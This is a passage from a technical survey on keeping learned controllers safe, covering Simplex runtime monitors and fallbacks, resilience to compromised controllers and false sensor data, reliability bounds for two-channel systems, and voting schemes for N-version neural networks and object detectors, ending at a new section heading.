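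*Ringmaster* (2026) tests isolation more directly, using a protected area built into a drone's processor. The path planner ran inside this area, which also controlled the LiDAR. The drone did not hit an obstacle that appeared in its path, even when Linux was deliberately starved of resources or crashed completely. The experiments also showed that if the connection to the autopilot is unprotected, any program on the drone's companion computer can take control of the aircraft and crash it, however well the planner works.

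### When an attacker controls the learned side

If the separation holds, Simplex can contain a compromised network, because its safety proof covers any command the learned controller can send.

The monitor still has to check for the right kind of danger. Mohan and colleagues discuss Stuxnet, malware that damaged industrial equipment by changing the speed of its motors. The normal frequency range was 807 to 1,210 Hz, but in one sequence Stuxnet set a motor to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz. A monitor that didn't check for frequencies outside the normal range would have let these commands through.

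The Secure System Simplex design also checked the controller's timing for signs of an intruder. The control program for an inverted pendulum normally took 4.8 to 5.4 µs per cycle, and a separate trusted chip switched to the fallback if the time fell outside 4.6 to 5.7 µs. This detected added code within 6 µs, whereas a monitor that watched only the pendulum took 100 ms according to the paper's text, or 10 ms according to its table.

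This method suits simple control programs with very regular timing. The neural network on the Furuta pendulum had response times that varied by more than 3,600 µs, so a window wide enough for normal operation could also leave time for an attacker's code to run.

Another approach allows for an attacker who takes over the whole computer, including the fallback. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, regularly restart the computer from read-only memory. Each cycle has three steps:

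1. The computer restarts with its external connections disabled, apart from the sensors and actuators.
2. The fallback controls the system while a program calculates a safe time for the next restart. Even under the worst possible commands, the system must stay safe until that restart finishes and still be recoverable afterwards.
3. The program sets an isolated timer, then starts the main controller and enables the external connections.

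The attacker can't change the timer, because it accepts only one setting per restart. If the system is too close to danger for any restart time to be safe, the fallback stays in control until the system has moved far enough away. The guarantee holds even if the attacker returns as soon as the connections open.

Restarts reduce the main controller's availability more when the physical system can become unsafe quickly. In a simulated warehouse, the temperature controller could run for up to 6,235 s between restarts and was available 99.9% of the time. A laboratory helicopter allowed at most 1.23 s between restarts and its computer took 0.39 s to reboot, so its main controller was available only 64.3% of the time.

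### False sensor data

Isolation does not protect the monitor from false measurements. Abdi and colleagues assume correct sensor readings, and their guarantee excludes sensor jamming. On the rover, a false LiDAR reading would enter the safe domain directly and could mislead both the network and the monitor. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one.

More sensors can help if an attacker can't control too many of them. Suppose one sensor places an obstacle 30 m away and another places it 60 m away. If either could be false, the monitor can't tell which to use. With a third sensor and at most one false reading, the monitor can use the distance that at least two sensors report.

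*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for linear systems with no measurement noise or reaction delay. The attacker controls up to q measurement channels, and the monitor may interrupt the learned controller only after the system leaves its normal operating region. The monitor can guarantee safety if it could still determine the safety-relevant quantities after losing any 2q channels.

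The number is 2q because q false channels can make q correct ones look false. If the condition fails, a dangerous state and a harmless one can produce identical measurements, so neither more computation nor a better detector can tell them apart. The attack also works only if the compromised controller can drive the system into the dangerous state, which is impossible in some systems with few actuators.

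A monitor can still keep the system safe by considering every state that fits the measurements and switching if any is too close to danger. Al-Eryani tested this on a simulated radio network in which a load deviation above 1 was unsafe and the attacker controlled two of eight channels. A monitor that accepted the harmless explanation of the measurements let the deviation reach 52.9, while one that considered every explanation kept it to 0.58.

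In Al-Eryani's radio network, three measurements from trusted sensors, which the attacker could not influence, were enough to tolerate false data on all six other channels. But these results come from a simplified linear model, and measurement noise weakens the guarantee.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, applied a similar idea to a real drone. For every combination of sensors that could be correct, their filter computes the states the drone could be in. It then alters the command as the filters described earlier do, but the new command must be safe for all of those states. With eight measurements and up to two false ones, it would have to check 28 combinations. In their experiments with a sensor attack, the drone behaved unsafely without this filter and stayed safe with it.

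The guarantee requires limits on the number of attacked sensors and on the noise in the others. It also requires that there always be a command that is safe for every possible state. When no such command existed, Tan and colleagues commanded the drone to stop moving. They considered this safe for their test, but the proof does not cover it.

### Provoking the fallback

An attacker may only need to make the system stop. A monitor that switches to the fallback whenever the measurements could have a dangerous explanation lets the attacker trigger that switch. Al-Eryani shows that once the attacker can push the system as far as the switching threshold, no monitor using the same measurements can prevent this without giving up safety.

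The attacker may not need to falsify any data. Someone could repeatedly throw boxes in front of the rover, and each box would cause a justified stop that lasts until an operator clears it. A compromised network could trigger the fallback by sending dangerous commands every time it regains control. The pendulum would stay up, but control would keep passing between the network and the fallback.

Engineers can end the cycle by locking out the learned controller after several handovers, but the system then loses the performance they added the network for. A stopped rover can usually wait for help, but some other systems cannot stay in fallback mode indefinitely. In the artificial pancreas described earlier, the fallback switches off the insulin pump, so an attacker who kept it in that mode would eventually endanger the patient through too little insulin. A fallback for such a system has to provide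 enough of the essential service to keep the patient safe until someone repairs the system.

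## How much reliability a monitor and fallback add

Simplex keeps a system safe only if the monitor, the fallback and the assumptions behind them are right, and engineers can't be certain of that. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to include this uncertainty in reliability calculations. They began with systems that have two *channels*, separate subsystems that can each bring the system to a safe state, so the system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.

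Littlewood and Rushby use the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. Instead, it had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if no design fault would make it fail, however long it ran. An assessor who isn't sure that a channel is perfect can give a probability, pnp, that it is not.

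### Why the two probabilities multiply

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The bound takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or not before any demand arrives, so its imperfection doesn't change the chance that A fails on a particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

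The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails with probability at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Testing the system directly to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would take about 460,000 failure-free demands by the formula given earlier, whereas showing 10⁻³ for A takes 4,600.

Two ordinary failure probabilities don't multiply in this way, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else, so its failure probability is 10⁻³. If their failures on hard demands are otherwise unrelated, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the product of 10⁻⁶. The correct formula adds a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are hard for both channels. Assessors rarely know this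 covariance, so Littlewood and Rushby avoid needing it by assuming the worst case, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The figure of 10⁻⁵ is an average over two cases. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails from a design fault, and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as A. Over 10,000 demands, a system that failed at a constant rate of one demand in 100,000 would have a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. With a possibly perfect B, the chance is at most about 1%, because the system can fail only if B is imperfect.

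### When doubts about the channels are linked

The multiplication is valid if the assessor knows both probabilities, but in practice they are estimates, and the doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would be a reason to doubt B too.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the requirements, in which case pfd_A is 10⁻⁴ and pnp_B is 10⁻³. If they didn't, the values are 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The averages are about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 1.1 × 10⁻², and multiplying them gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of the products is 10⁻⁴, about eight times higher, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels.

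Littlewood and Rushby's answer is to add a term C for the probability of a fault that affects both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd_A × pnp_B.

They argue that such faults are the only sound reason for the doubts to be linked, so a cautious value for C removes the problem. They suggest 10⁻⁵, a limit British nuclear assessors use for common causes, which makes the total in the example 2 × 10⁻⁵. However, C also limits how much better channels can help. With 10⁻⁴ for each channel, the product is 10⁻⁸, but the total is still just over 10⁻⁵, far above the 10⁻⁹ that aviation requires.

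Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, derive bounds that hold however an assessor's doubts about the two channels are related. If the assessor is 95% confident that channel A's probability of failure on demand (pfd_A) is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that channel B's probability of not being perfect (pnp_B) is below 10⁻², they can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷, the product of the two bounds. The system can exceed 10⁻⁷ only if at least one of the claims is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two 5% doubts.

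This leaves a 10% doubt, and the confidence bound doesn't limit how bad the system could be in that case. If both claims are wrong, A might always fail and B might be imperfect, so the worst-case average failure probability is about 0.05, which is too high to be useful for a safety system. If the assessor is also certain that pfd_A is below 10⁻³ and pnp_B is below 10⁻¹, the paper's formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

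The paper also gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for an assessor whose average estimate for each channel is no higher than the claim for it. This bound is too low, because the stated beliefs allow a nine-in-a-million chance that A always fails and B is imperfect, which alone contributes 9 × 10⁻⁶. A safe bound under these beliefs is 10⁻⁵, which is the limit on A's average and assumes no benefit from B.

### Testing a channel that may be perfect

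Failure-free tests are weak evidence that a channel is perfect, since one that fails once in a billion demands would almost certainly pass them too. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability no higher than some tiny value ε. If ε is 10⁻⁴, a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year has about a 99% chance of going 50 years without failing.

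If q is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε(1 − q) + pfd_A × q.

With ε = 10⁻⁷, pfd_A = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the bound is 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as before. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ increases it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so an ε that is small enough for one reactor's lifetime may still be too large for the bound to be useful.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how failure-free tests of B would improve the bound. In one example, ε was 10⁻⁶, the claim for pfd_A was 10⁻⁴, and the assessor began with a strong belief that B was perfect (a probability of at least 0.9). Each result in the last column holds with at least 85% confidence:

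| Failure-free tests of B | Upper bound on q | Upper bound on the system's failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000013 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first 100,000 tests reduce the bound by only a factor of three. Tests can't easily distinguish a channel just worse than ε from a quasi-perfect one until there are several times 1/ε of them, and 1/ε is a million here. With an initial belief of 0.22, 100,000 tests leave q at 0.74, so most of the confidence in B must come from its simplicity and from proof.

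### Failures to act and unwanted actions

Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to continuously operating systems in which a complex channel does the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm so that another system can take over. They count two kinds of failure. In a *failure to act*, the complex channel does something unsafe and the monitor misses it. In an *unwanted action*, the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. The hourly rates are

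failures to act ≤ M₁ + F_A × P₁

unwanted actions ≤ M₂ + F_B × P₂.

F_A is the complex channel's failure rate, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting those failures. P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding unwanted alarms, and F_B is the rate at which it would then raise them. M₁ and M₂ cover parts that both channels share, such as sensors. Multiplying each rate by the loss from one such failure and adding the results gives the total risk per hour.

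If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 hours and P₁ is 10⁻³, multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁷ failures to act per hour. P₁ can be fairly large because a failure to act also requires the complex channel to fail, whereas an error in the monitor alone can cause an unwanted action. If unwanted actions are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests show that F_B is small.

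A Simplex monitor usually can't avoid every unneeded switch to the fallback, because the region it treats as recoverable is smaller than the true recoverable region. P₂ is then effectively 1, so engineers have to measure the rate of unneeded switches in operation.

### What has to be perfect in Simplex

In the reactor, either channel can act without the other. A Simplex fallback acts only when the monitor hands over control, and the handover works only if the plant model (the equations for how the vehicle or process moves) and the measurements are right. The product therefore applies only if "perfect" covers the monitor, fallback, plant model and sensing together, and the timing and separation they rely on.

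| Part | What a proof can cover | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The program follows the switching rule, and the rule keeps the modelled system safe | Whether the rule checks for the right danger |
| Fallback | It keeps the modelled system safe from every state in the region | Whether the real brakes or motors respond as modelled |
| Plant model | What follows from its equations | Whether the equations fit the real vehicle, for example on a wet road |
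| Sensing | Detection under stated conditions, as with the LiDAR detector | How often fog, dirt or a broken sensor violates those conditions |

Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly verified software. The probability has to allow for mistakes in the specification and the verification tools as well as in the program. A single failure in testing disproves perfection, and they would then replace the whole channel.

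They argue that perfection is the wrong measure for sensing. A sensor may work on one demand and fail on the next, so it has a probability of failure, just as A does. If the monitor and the learned controller share a sensor, the sensor's failures belong in M₁, which is not reduced by multiplication. Giving the monitor its own sensor removes these failures from M₁, but then both channels have ordinary failure probabilities, and engineers have to find out how often both fail together.

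Suppose a car's network sends a dangerous command on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor, fallback and plant model each have a 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that at least one of the three is flawed is at most 3%, however the flaws are related, so this part of the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per trip. If a shared sensor also causes a crash on one trip in 10,000, the total bound is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per trip. Removing every flaw from the monitor, fallback and plant model would reduce that total by less than a quarter.

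A learned monitor cannot plausibly be perfect, and engineers can only estimate how many dangerous errors it catches. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that receives the same inputs as the component it watches, predicts how risky the component's output is and can trigger a fallback.

### Why retraining can reduce coverage

*Coverage* is the share of the learned component's dangerous errors that the monitor detects and the fallback then handles. If the component makes dangerous errors at rate e and coverage is c, the rate of unhandled dangerous errors is e(1 − c).

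Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on 1% of demands and coverage is 99%. In 10,000 demands it makes 100 errors, and one goes unhandled. Retraining cuts the error rate to 0.1%, but coverage falls to 80%. The network now makes only ten errors, but two go unhandled, so the whole system is half as safe even though the network alone is ten times safer. Coverage would have to stay at 90% or higher for the system to be at least as safe as it was before retraining.

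Coverage can fall without making the system less safe. If a safeguard handles 99 of 100 errors, and retraining removes 90 of those 99 and changes nothing else, coverage drops from 99% to 90%, but there is still only one unhandled error. The system becomes less safe only if retraining introduces errors that the safeguard can't handle or makes existing unhandled errors more frequent. Engineers can't rule this out, because retraining may have changed any of the weights.

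In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini argued that designs with a main part and a checker have the same assessment problems as N-version programming, in a subtler form. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) later looked for these problems in a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A neural network learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and they saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used LiDAR and hand-written rules to detect obstacles and brake.

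They ran each version of the network in 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed each run with the monitor allowed to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This measured how many of the same crashes it could prevent, but it also meant that the monitor couldn't cause any. The second and fifth versions compare as follows, with crashes given per kilometre:

| Traffic | Crashes, network alone (2nd → 5th) | Coverage (2nd → 5th) | Crashes with monitor (2nd → 5th) |
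|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four traffic conditions, the fifth version crashed less often than the second without the monitor but more often with it. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. An engineer who reused the monitor coverage measured for the second version would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth, but the measured rate was 0.174.

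The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but it doesn't show that it is common. The networks came from a single course of training and drove very badly, crashing at least once every four kilometres or so without the monitor. The 4% difference in normal traffic could also be due to chance, since each version had only 600 runs there. The fifth version was safer than the first in every condition, even with the monitor.

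Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a network on the monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. It would probably lower coverage, because the training targets errors the monitor catches and gives no signal about those it misses. Neural Simplex, described earlier, penalises commands that the monitor rejects. This is safe if the monitor rejects every unrecoverable command, but if it misses some, the penalty would not correct them.

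Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. Demonstrating an unhandled error rate of 10⁻⁴ would require another 46,000 failure-free demands each time.

Retraining can't make the possibly-perfect bound too optimistic about the safeguard, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect safeguard catches nothing. Engineers have to measure the new pfd_A, but pnp_B carries over as long as the safeguard and its operating conditions stay the same.

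### Choosing the switching threshold

Unneeded switches to the fallback can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and an unwanted reset once blanked an airliner's displays while its pilots were recovering from a stall. In the simulated car, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.5% is one false alarm every 20 seconds on average. The experiment ignored these alarms, so its crash rates don't include the harm they could do.

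A monitor that switches earlier makes fewer late switches but more unneeded ones. Suppose the braking car adds a margin to its switching distance to allow for errors in its distance estimates. These errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m, and each stays constant during an approach to an obstacle. If the car overestimates the distance by more than the margin, the monitor switches too late and the car crashes.

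Suppose also that the network fails to brake on one approach in 10,000. On all other approaches it stays safe by a distance that averages 10 m, with a standard deviation of 3 m. The monitor makes an unneeded switch if this distance appears smaller than the margin, and one unneeded switch in 100,000 causes a rear-end collision. Per million approaches, the results are:

| Margin | Crashes from late switches | Unneeded switches | Crashes from unneeded switches | All crashes |
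|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 15.9 | 13,000 | 0.13 | 16.0 |
| 4 m | 2.3 | 48,000 | 0.48 | 2.8 |
| 6 m | 0.13 | 134,000 | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| 8 m | 0.003 | 290,000 | 2.90 | 2.9 |

Without the monitor there would be 100 crashes, so every margin in the table reduces crashes. The 6 m margin is the best of the four if all crashes are equally serious. Increasing it to 8 m nearly eliminates late switches but doubles the total number of crashes. If a rear-end collision does less harm than hitting the obstacle, a larger margin may be worthwhile.

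The best margin also depends on the network. If retraining cuts its failures to one in 100,000 approaches and changes nothing else, a 6 m margin gives 1.35 crashes and a 4 m margin gives 0.71. Unneeded switches are as frequent as before, but switching now prevents fewer crashes. Engineers therefore have to reconsider the margin after retraining, even if coverage hasn't changed.

Better measurements reduce both kinds of error. Halving the standard deviation of the distance estimates to 1 m would allow a 3 m margin, and the original network would then have about 0.27 crashes per million approaches in total.

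Checking a more suitable property can have the same effect. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor measured the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the monitor's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this rule to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

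## How several versions are run and their outputs combined

An N-version system has no verified fallback and no model of the vehicle. Its protection comes from comparing the versions, so it depends on how developers produce them and on what the voter does when they disagree. Building and running one takes five steps:

1. Engineers write one specification. For an ordinary program, it states the required output for each input. For a learned component, it is mostly a definition of the task and a set of labelled examples.
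2. Separate teams write the versions, or separate training runs produce them from different network structures or data. Coding agents can now write them too, as in an experiment that Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes.
3. Every version receives the same input. Some learned systems instead give each version its own camera's view of the same scene.
4. The voter waits until all the versions have answered or a deadline passes.
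5. The voter turns the answers into one output, or into a refusal to answer.

The teams work separately so that they don't copy one another's mistakes, but they all need to know when the specification changes. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a procedure in which a coordinator answers the teams' questions and sends every correction to all of them. In one NASA experiment, the coordinator received an average of 150 questions per team, compared with 11 in a later experiment elsewhere.

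### How this differs from an ordinary ensemble

Machine-learning developers often combine several models into an *ensemble*, but they usually train and judge it as one model, and they may train each member to correct the errors of earlier ones. In an N-version system, each version must do the whole task alone, and the voter needs the separate answers because it can detect an error only when they disagree. Averaging can hide disagreement. For example, two networks that output pedestrian probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two that both output 0.5.

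*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) describes a cascading ensemble for road signs. An extra network estimates whether the first model will classify an image correctly. If that seems unlikely, the image goes to a second model, trained only on images the first stage had rejected, and then to a third. Because the later models specialise in the rejected images, they can't check the first model as separate versions would.

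On 12,630 test images, the first model alone was right on 62.5% and wrong on 37.5%. The cascade was right on 64.1%, wrong on 7.9%, and gave no answer on 28.0%. Most of the drop in errors came from leaving images unanswered, since the cascade was still wrong on 32.7% of images when it had to answer every time. But the first model alone would have classified about a quarter of the unanswered images correctly.

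### Voting rules

The table shows the common rules applied to three versions of the braking network.

| Rule | What the voter passes on | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-out-of-3 | The answer at least two versions give | Brake, coast, brake | Brake |
| Unanimity | The answer all versions give, or nothing | Brake, coast, brake | No answer |
| Median | The middle number | Brake at 6.0, 5.8 and 0 m/s² | 5.8 m/s² |
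| Weighted vote | The answer with the largest total weight | Brake (weight 4.6), coast (2.2), coast (2.2) | Brake |
| Soft vote | The average probability, compared with a threshold of 0.5 | Pedestrian at 0.40, 0.40 and 0.95 | Brake, since the average is 0.58 |

Suppose three versions choose between braking and coasting by a 2-out-of-3 vote. If each version gives the wrong command on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, the vote is wrong on only about 0.03%. The gain is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested for such shared failures in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

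Whether wrong versions agree also depends on the number of possible answers. When the only choices are braking and coasting, two wrong versions out of three always agree and outvote the correct one. With 43 types of road sign, two wrong versions may well choose different signs, so the voter finds no majority instead of a wrong one. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) therefore separated agreement from correctness in its reliability model. It also proposed consensus majority voting, which can accept the largest group of matching answers even if it is not a majority. If five versions read a speed limit as 50, 50, 60, 70 and 80, this rule selects 50, while a strict majority vote gives no answer.

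A median vote doesn't require the outputs to match exactly, and one wild value can't move the result outside the range of two good ones. When an output has several parts, though, taking the median of each one separately can be dangerous. Suppose one network swerves left around an obstacle, another swerves right, and a third brakes in a straight line. All three commands are safe, but the median steering angle is straight ahead and the median braking force is zero, so the car drives into the obstacle. Bishop makes the same point about railway signals, where a voter has to choose a consistent set of outputs rather than vote on each one separately.

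The weights in the table come from the formula ln((1 − p)/p), where p is a version's error rate. These weights are the best choice for a yes-or-no decision if both answers are equally common and failures are independent. A version with a 1% error rate gets a weight of 4.6, and one with a 10% error rate gets 2.2. The two weaker versions have a combined weight of only 4.4, so the system always gives the same answer as its best version alone.

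A soft vote can produce the right answer when most of the networks are wrong, as in the table, but it can also let one network that is wrong with high confidence override two correct ones. If the networks give pedestrian probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05, the average is 0.42 and the car doesn't brake.

### When correct versions disagree

Sometimes the voter finds no majority even though nothing is faulty. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that versions can't be guaranteed to agree if they make decisions by comparing the results of finite-precision calculations. Different methods of calculation round differently, and near a threshold a tiny difference can change the decision.

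Three correct programs can send the voter three different commands when their calculations differ slightly near a threshold. Suppose three hand-written braking programs first compare the tyres' grip with 0.5 to choose between wet-road and dry-road braking. Program A calculates a grip of 0.4999999 and brakes at 3 m/s², the wet-road setting. Programs B and C calculate 0.5000001, so they choose dry-road braking and then compare the required deceleration with 4 m/s². B calculates 3.9999999 and brakes at 4 m/s², while C calculates 4.0000001 and brakes at 6 m/s².

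Rounding the numbers before comparing them doesn't solve the problem, because numbers as close as 0.4499999 and 0.4500001 still round to 0.4 and 0.5. A voter that accepts nearly equal outputs doesn't help either when the commands are this far apart. Tolerances can also produce inconsistent matches. With a tolerance of 0.5, the value 1.4 matches both 1.0 and 1.8, but those two don't match each other.

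The usual remedy is a *cross-check point*, where the programs vote on an intermediate number and then all use the agreed value in the comparison. The specification must therefore require every program to calculate that number, which Bishop warns could make the designs less diverse.

Some systems can tolerate the problem. When a reactor is on the borderline of a shutdown condition, either decision is acceptable, and new measurements soon settle whether to shut it down. Many control systems also correct small differences through feedback from the plant. But if two trains approach a junction and either could safely go first, the versions must agree on which train to stop.

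Cross-check points are harder to use with neural networks. Two networks trained separately have no intermediate quantities with a shared meaning, so the voter can compare only their outputs. Those outputs also differ by far more than rounding errors. One network may give a pedestrian a score of 0.45 and another 0.55, so with a threshold of 0.5, only the second reports a detection.

### Voting on detected objects

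An object detector outputs a list of labelled boxes, so the voter must first match the boxes that refer to the same object. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 100 pixels wide and equally tall, one shifted 30 pixels sideways, have an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54. A shift of 40 pixels gives 60/140, or 0.43.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, use a voting procedure with three steps. The voter puts all the boxes in one list, groups those with the same label and enough overlap, and applies one of three rules to each group:

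- The *affirmative* rule keeps an object if any version found it.
- The *consensus* rule keeps it if at least half of the versions did. With two versions, this is the same as the affirmative rule.
- The *unanimous* rule keeps it only if all of them did.

Suppose each of three detectors misses 10% of real objects, and each reports a false object at a particular spot in 1% of images. If their errors were independent, the results would be:

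| Rule | Real objects missed | Images with the false object |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Consensus | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Unanimous | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

For emergency braking, a missed object can cause a collision, while a false detection can cause an unneeded stop. Requiring unanimity is therefore not a cautious choice for object detection, because it deletes any bounding box the versions disagree about. If only one detector finds a pedestrian, the planner receives a clear road and no warning of the disagreement. When the versions vote on a brake command instead, disagreement produces a refusal, which the rest of the system can act on.

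### Coverage and certainty

Nagao and Machida wanted to measure how useful a set of detectors is before choosing a voting rule. For each image, they count all the real objects plus any false ones that the detectors reported. They then define two measures:

coverage = 1 − average share of these objects that every version gets wrong

certainty = 1 − average share that at least one version gets wrong.

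In their example, an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Older versions of these measures count an image as wrong if it contains any error, so both measures would be zero.

For any voting rule, they state that

certainty ≤ reliability ≤ coverage,

where reliability is the share of objects the whole system gets right. No vote can recover an object that every version gets wrong, and a vote shouldn't discard one that they all get right.

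The lower bound can fail because of how the voter groups boxes. If one detector's box is 30 pixels to the left of a pedestrian 100 pixels wide and another's is 30 pixels to the right, each box has an IoU of 0.54 with the true position and counts as correct. Their IoU with each other is only 0.25, so the voter treats them as two objects, and the unanimous rule deletes both.

The combined system cannot always reach the upper bound. Suppose the detector that missed the bicycle also reports a car that isn't there. This extra mistake raises coverage to 3/4, because there are now four objects to judge and the dog is still the only one that both detectors get wrong. But only one detector reports the bicycle, and only one reports the false car. The affirmative rule keeps both and the unanimous rule deletes both, so the system gets only two of the four right under either rule.

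Nagao and Machida tested the measures on 2,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. They also calculated *mean average precision* (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false ones. Starting with a small detector called YOLOv8n, they added four others with different structures:

| Measure | 1 detector | 2 detectors | 3 detectors | 4 detectors | 5 detectors |
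|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.806 | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Certainty | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| mAP, affirmative | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.563 |
| mAP, consensus | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.559 |
| mAP, unanimous | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.493 | 0.410 |

The gains are smaller relative to the best single detector, RetinaNet, which scored 0.588 alone. Nagao and Machida also tried all 35 groups of three from a pool of seven detectors, and the best group scored 0.593, a gain of 0.005 over RetinaNet. At least one detector was usually right, but the voting method could not identify which one.

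High coverage didn't guarantee a good system. The pair with the highest coverage, FCOS and SSD, scored 0.551 under the affirmative rule, lower than the 0.570 FCOS scored alone. Across the 35 groups of three, however, coverage correlated with mAP under the affirmative rule (0.72) and the consensus rule (0.61).

Nagao and Machida recommend the unanimous rule when certainty is high. Their results don't support this, because the rule had the lowest mAP in all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three. It might still suit a task in which false detections do much more harm than missed objects.

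Using one detector with several cameras worked worse. With five cameras spaced 0.3 m apart, coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but mAP under the affirmative rule fell from 0.522 to 0.387. Nagao and Machida scored the detections from every camera against the objects visible from the centre camera, and those objects can be displaced or hidden in the other views.

### Where a disagreement goes

Requiring two versions to agree is safer than running one only if the system can safely go without an answer when they disagree. Suppose two networks each give the wrong brake command on 1% of frames, independently. Both are wrong on 0.01% of frames, a hundredth as often as one network alone. But they disagree on 1.98% of frames, which at ten frames a second is about once every five seconds.

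Bishop compares such a pair with three versions under majority voting. He assumes, pessimistically, that all faulty versions fail in the same way. If each version has a 90% chance of having no faults, the pair has a 1% chance of being unsafe and the group of three a 2.8% chance. But there is an 18% chance that exactly one of the pair is faulty, in which case the system has no answer whenever that version fails. A group of three with one faulty version keeps working.

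A refusal has to lead to some action, and there are three common choices:

- **Repeat the decision.** The next camera frame may settle a borderline case. It won't help if one network fails on every view of the same person.
- **Use the last valid output.** This covers a brief disagreement, but the old command becomes less appropriate as the scene changes, so the designer has to limit how long it may stay in use.
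- **Hand over to a fallback.** In the Airbus design that Bishop describes, one computer checks another and the pair shuts down if they differ by too much. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over.

Handing over to a Simplex fallback works only if the system is in a recoverable state, which a voter doesn't check. At 20 m/s, waiting through three repeats of 0.1 s uses up 6 m of the available stopping distance. The designer has to allow for this delay or let a Simplex monitor cut it short. The voter also won't refuse to give an output when the versions make the same error, because their outputs agree.

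### Finding the track ahead of a train

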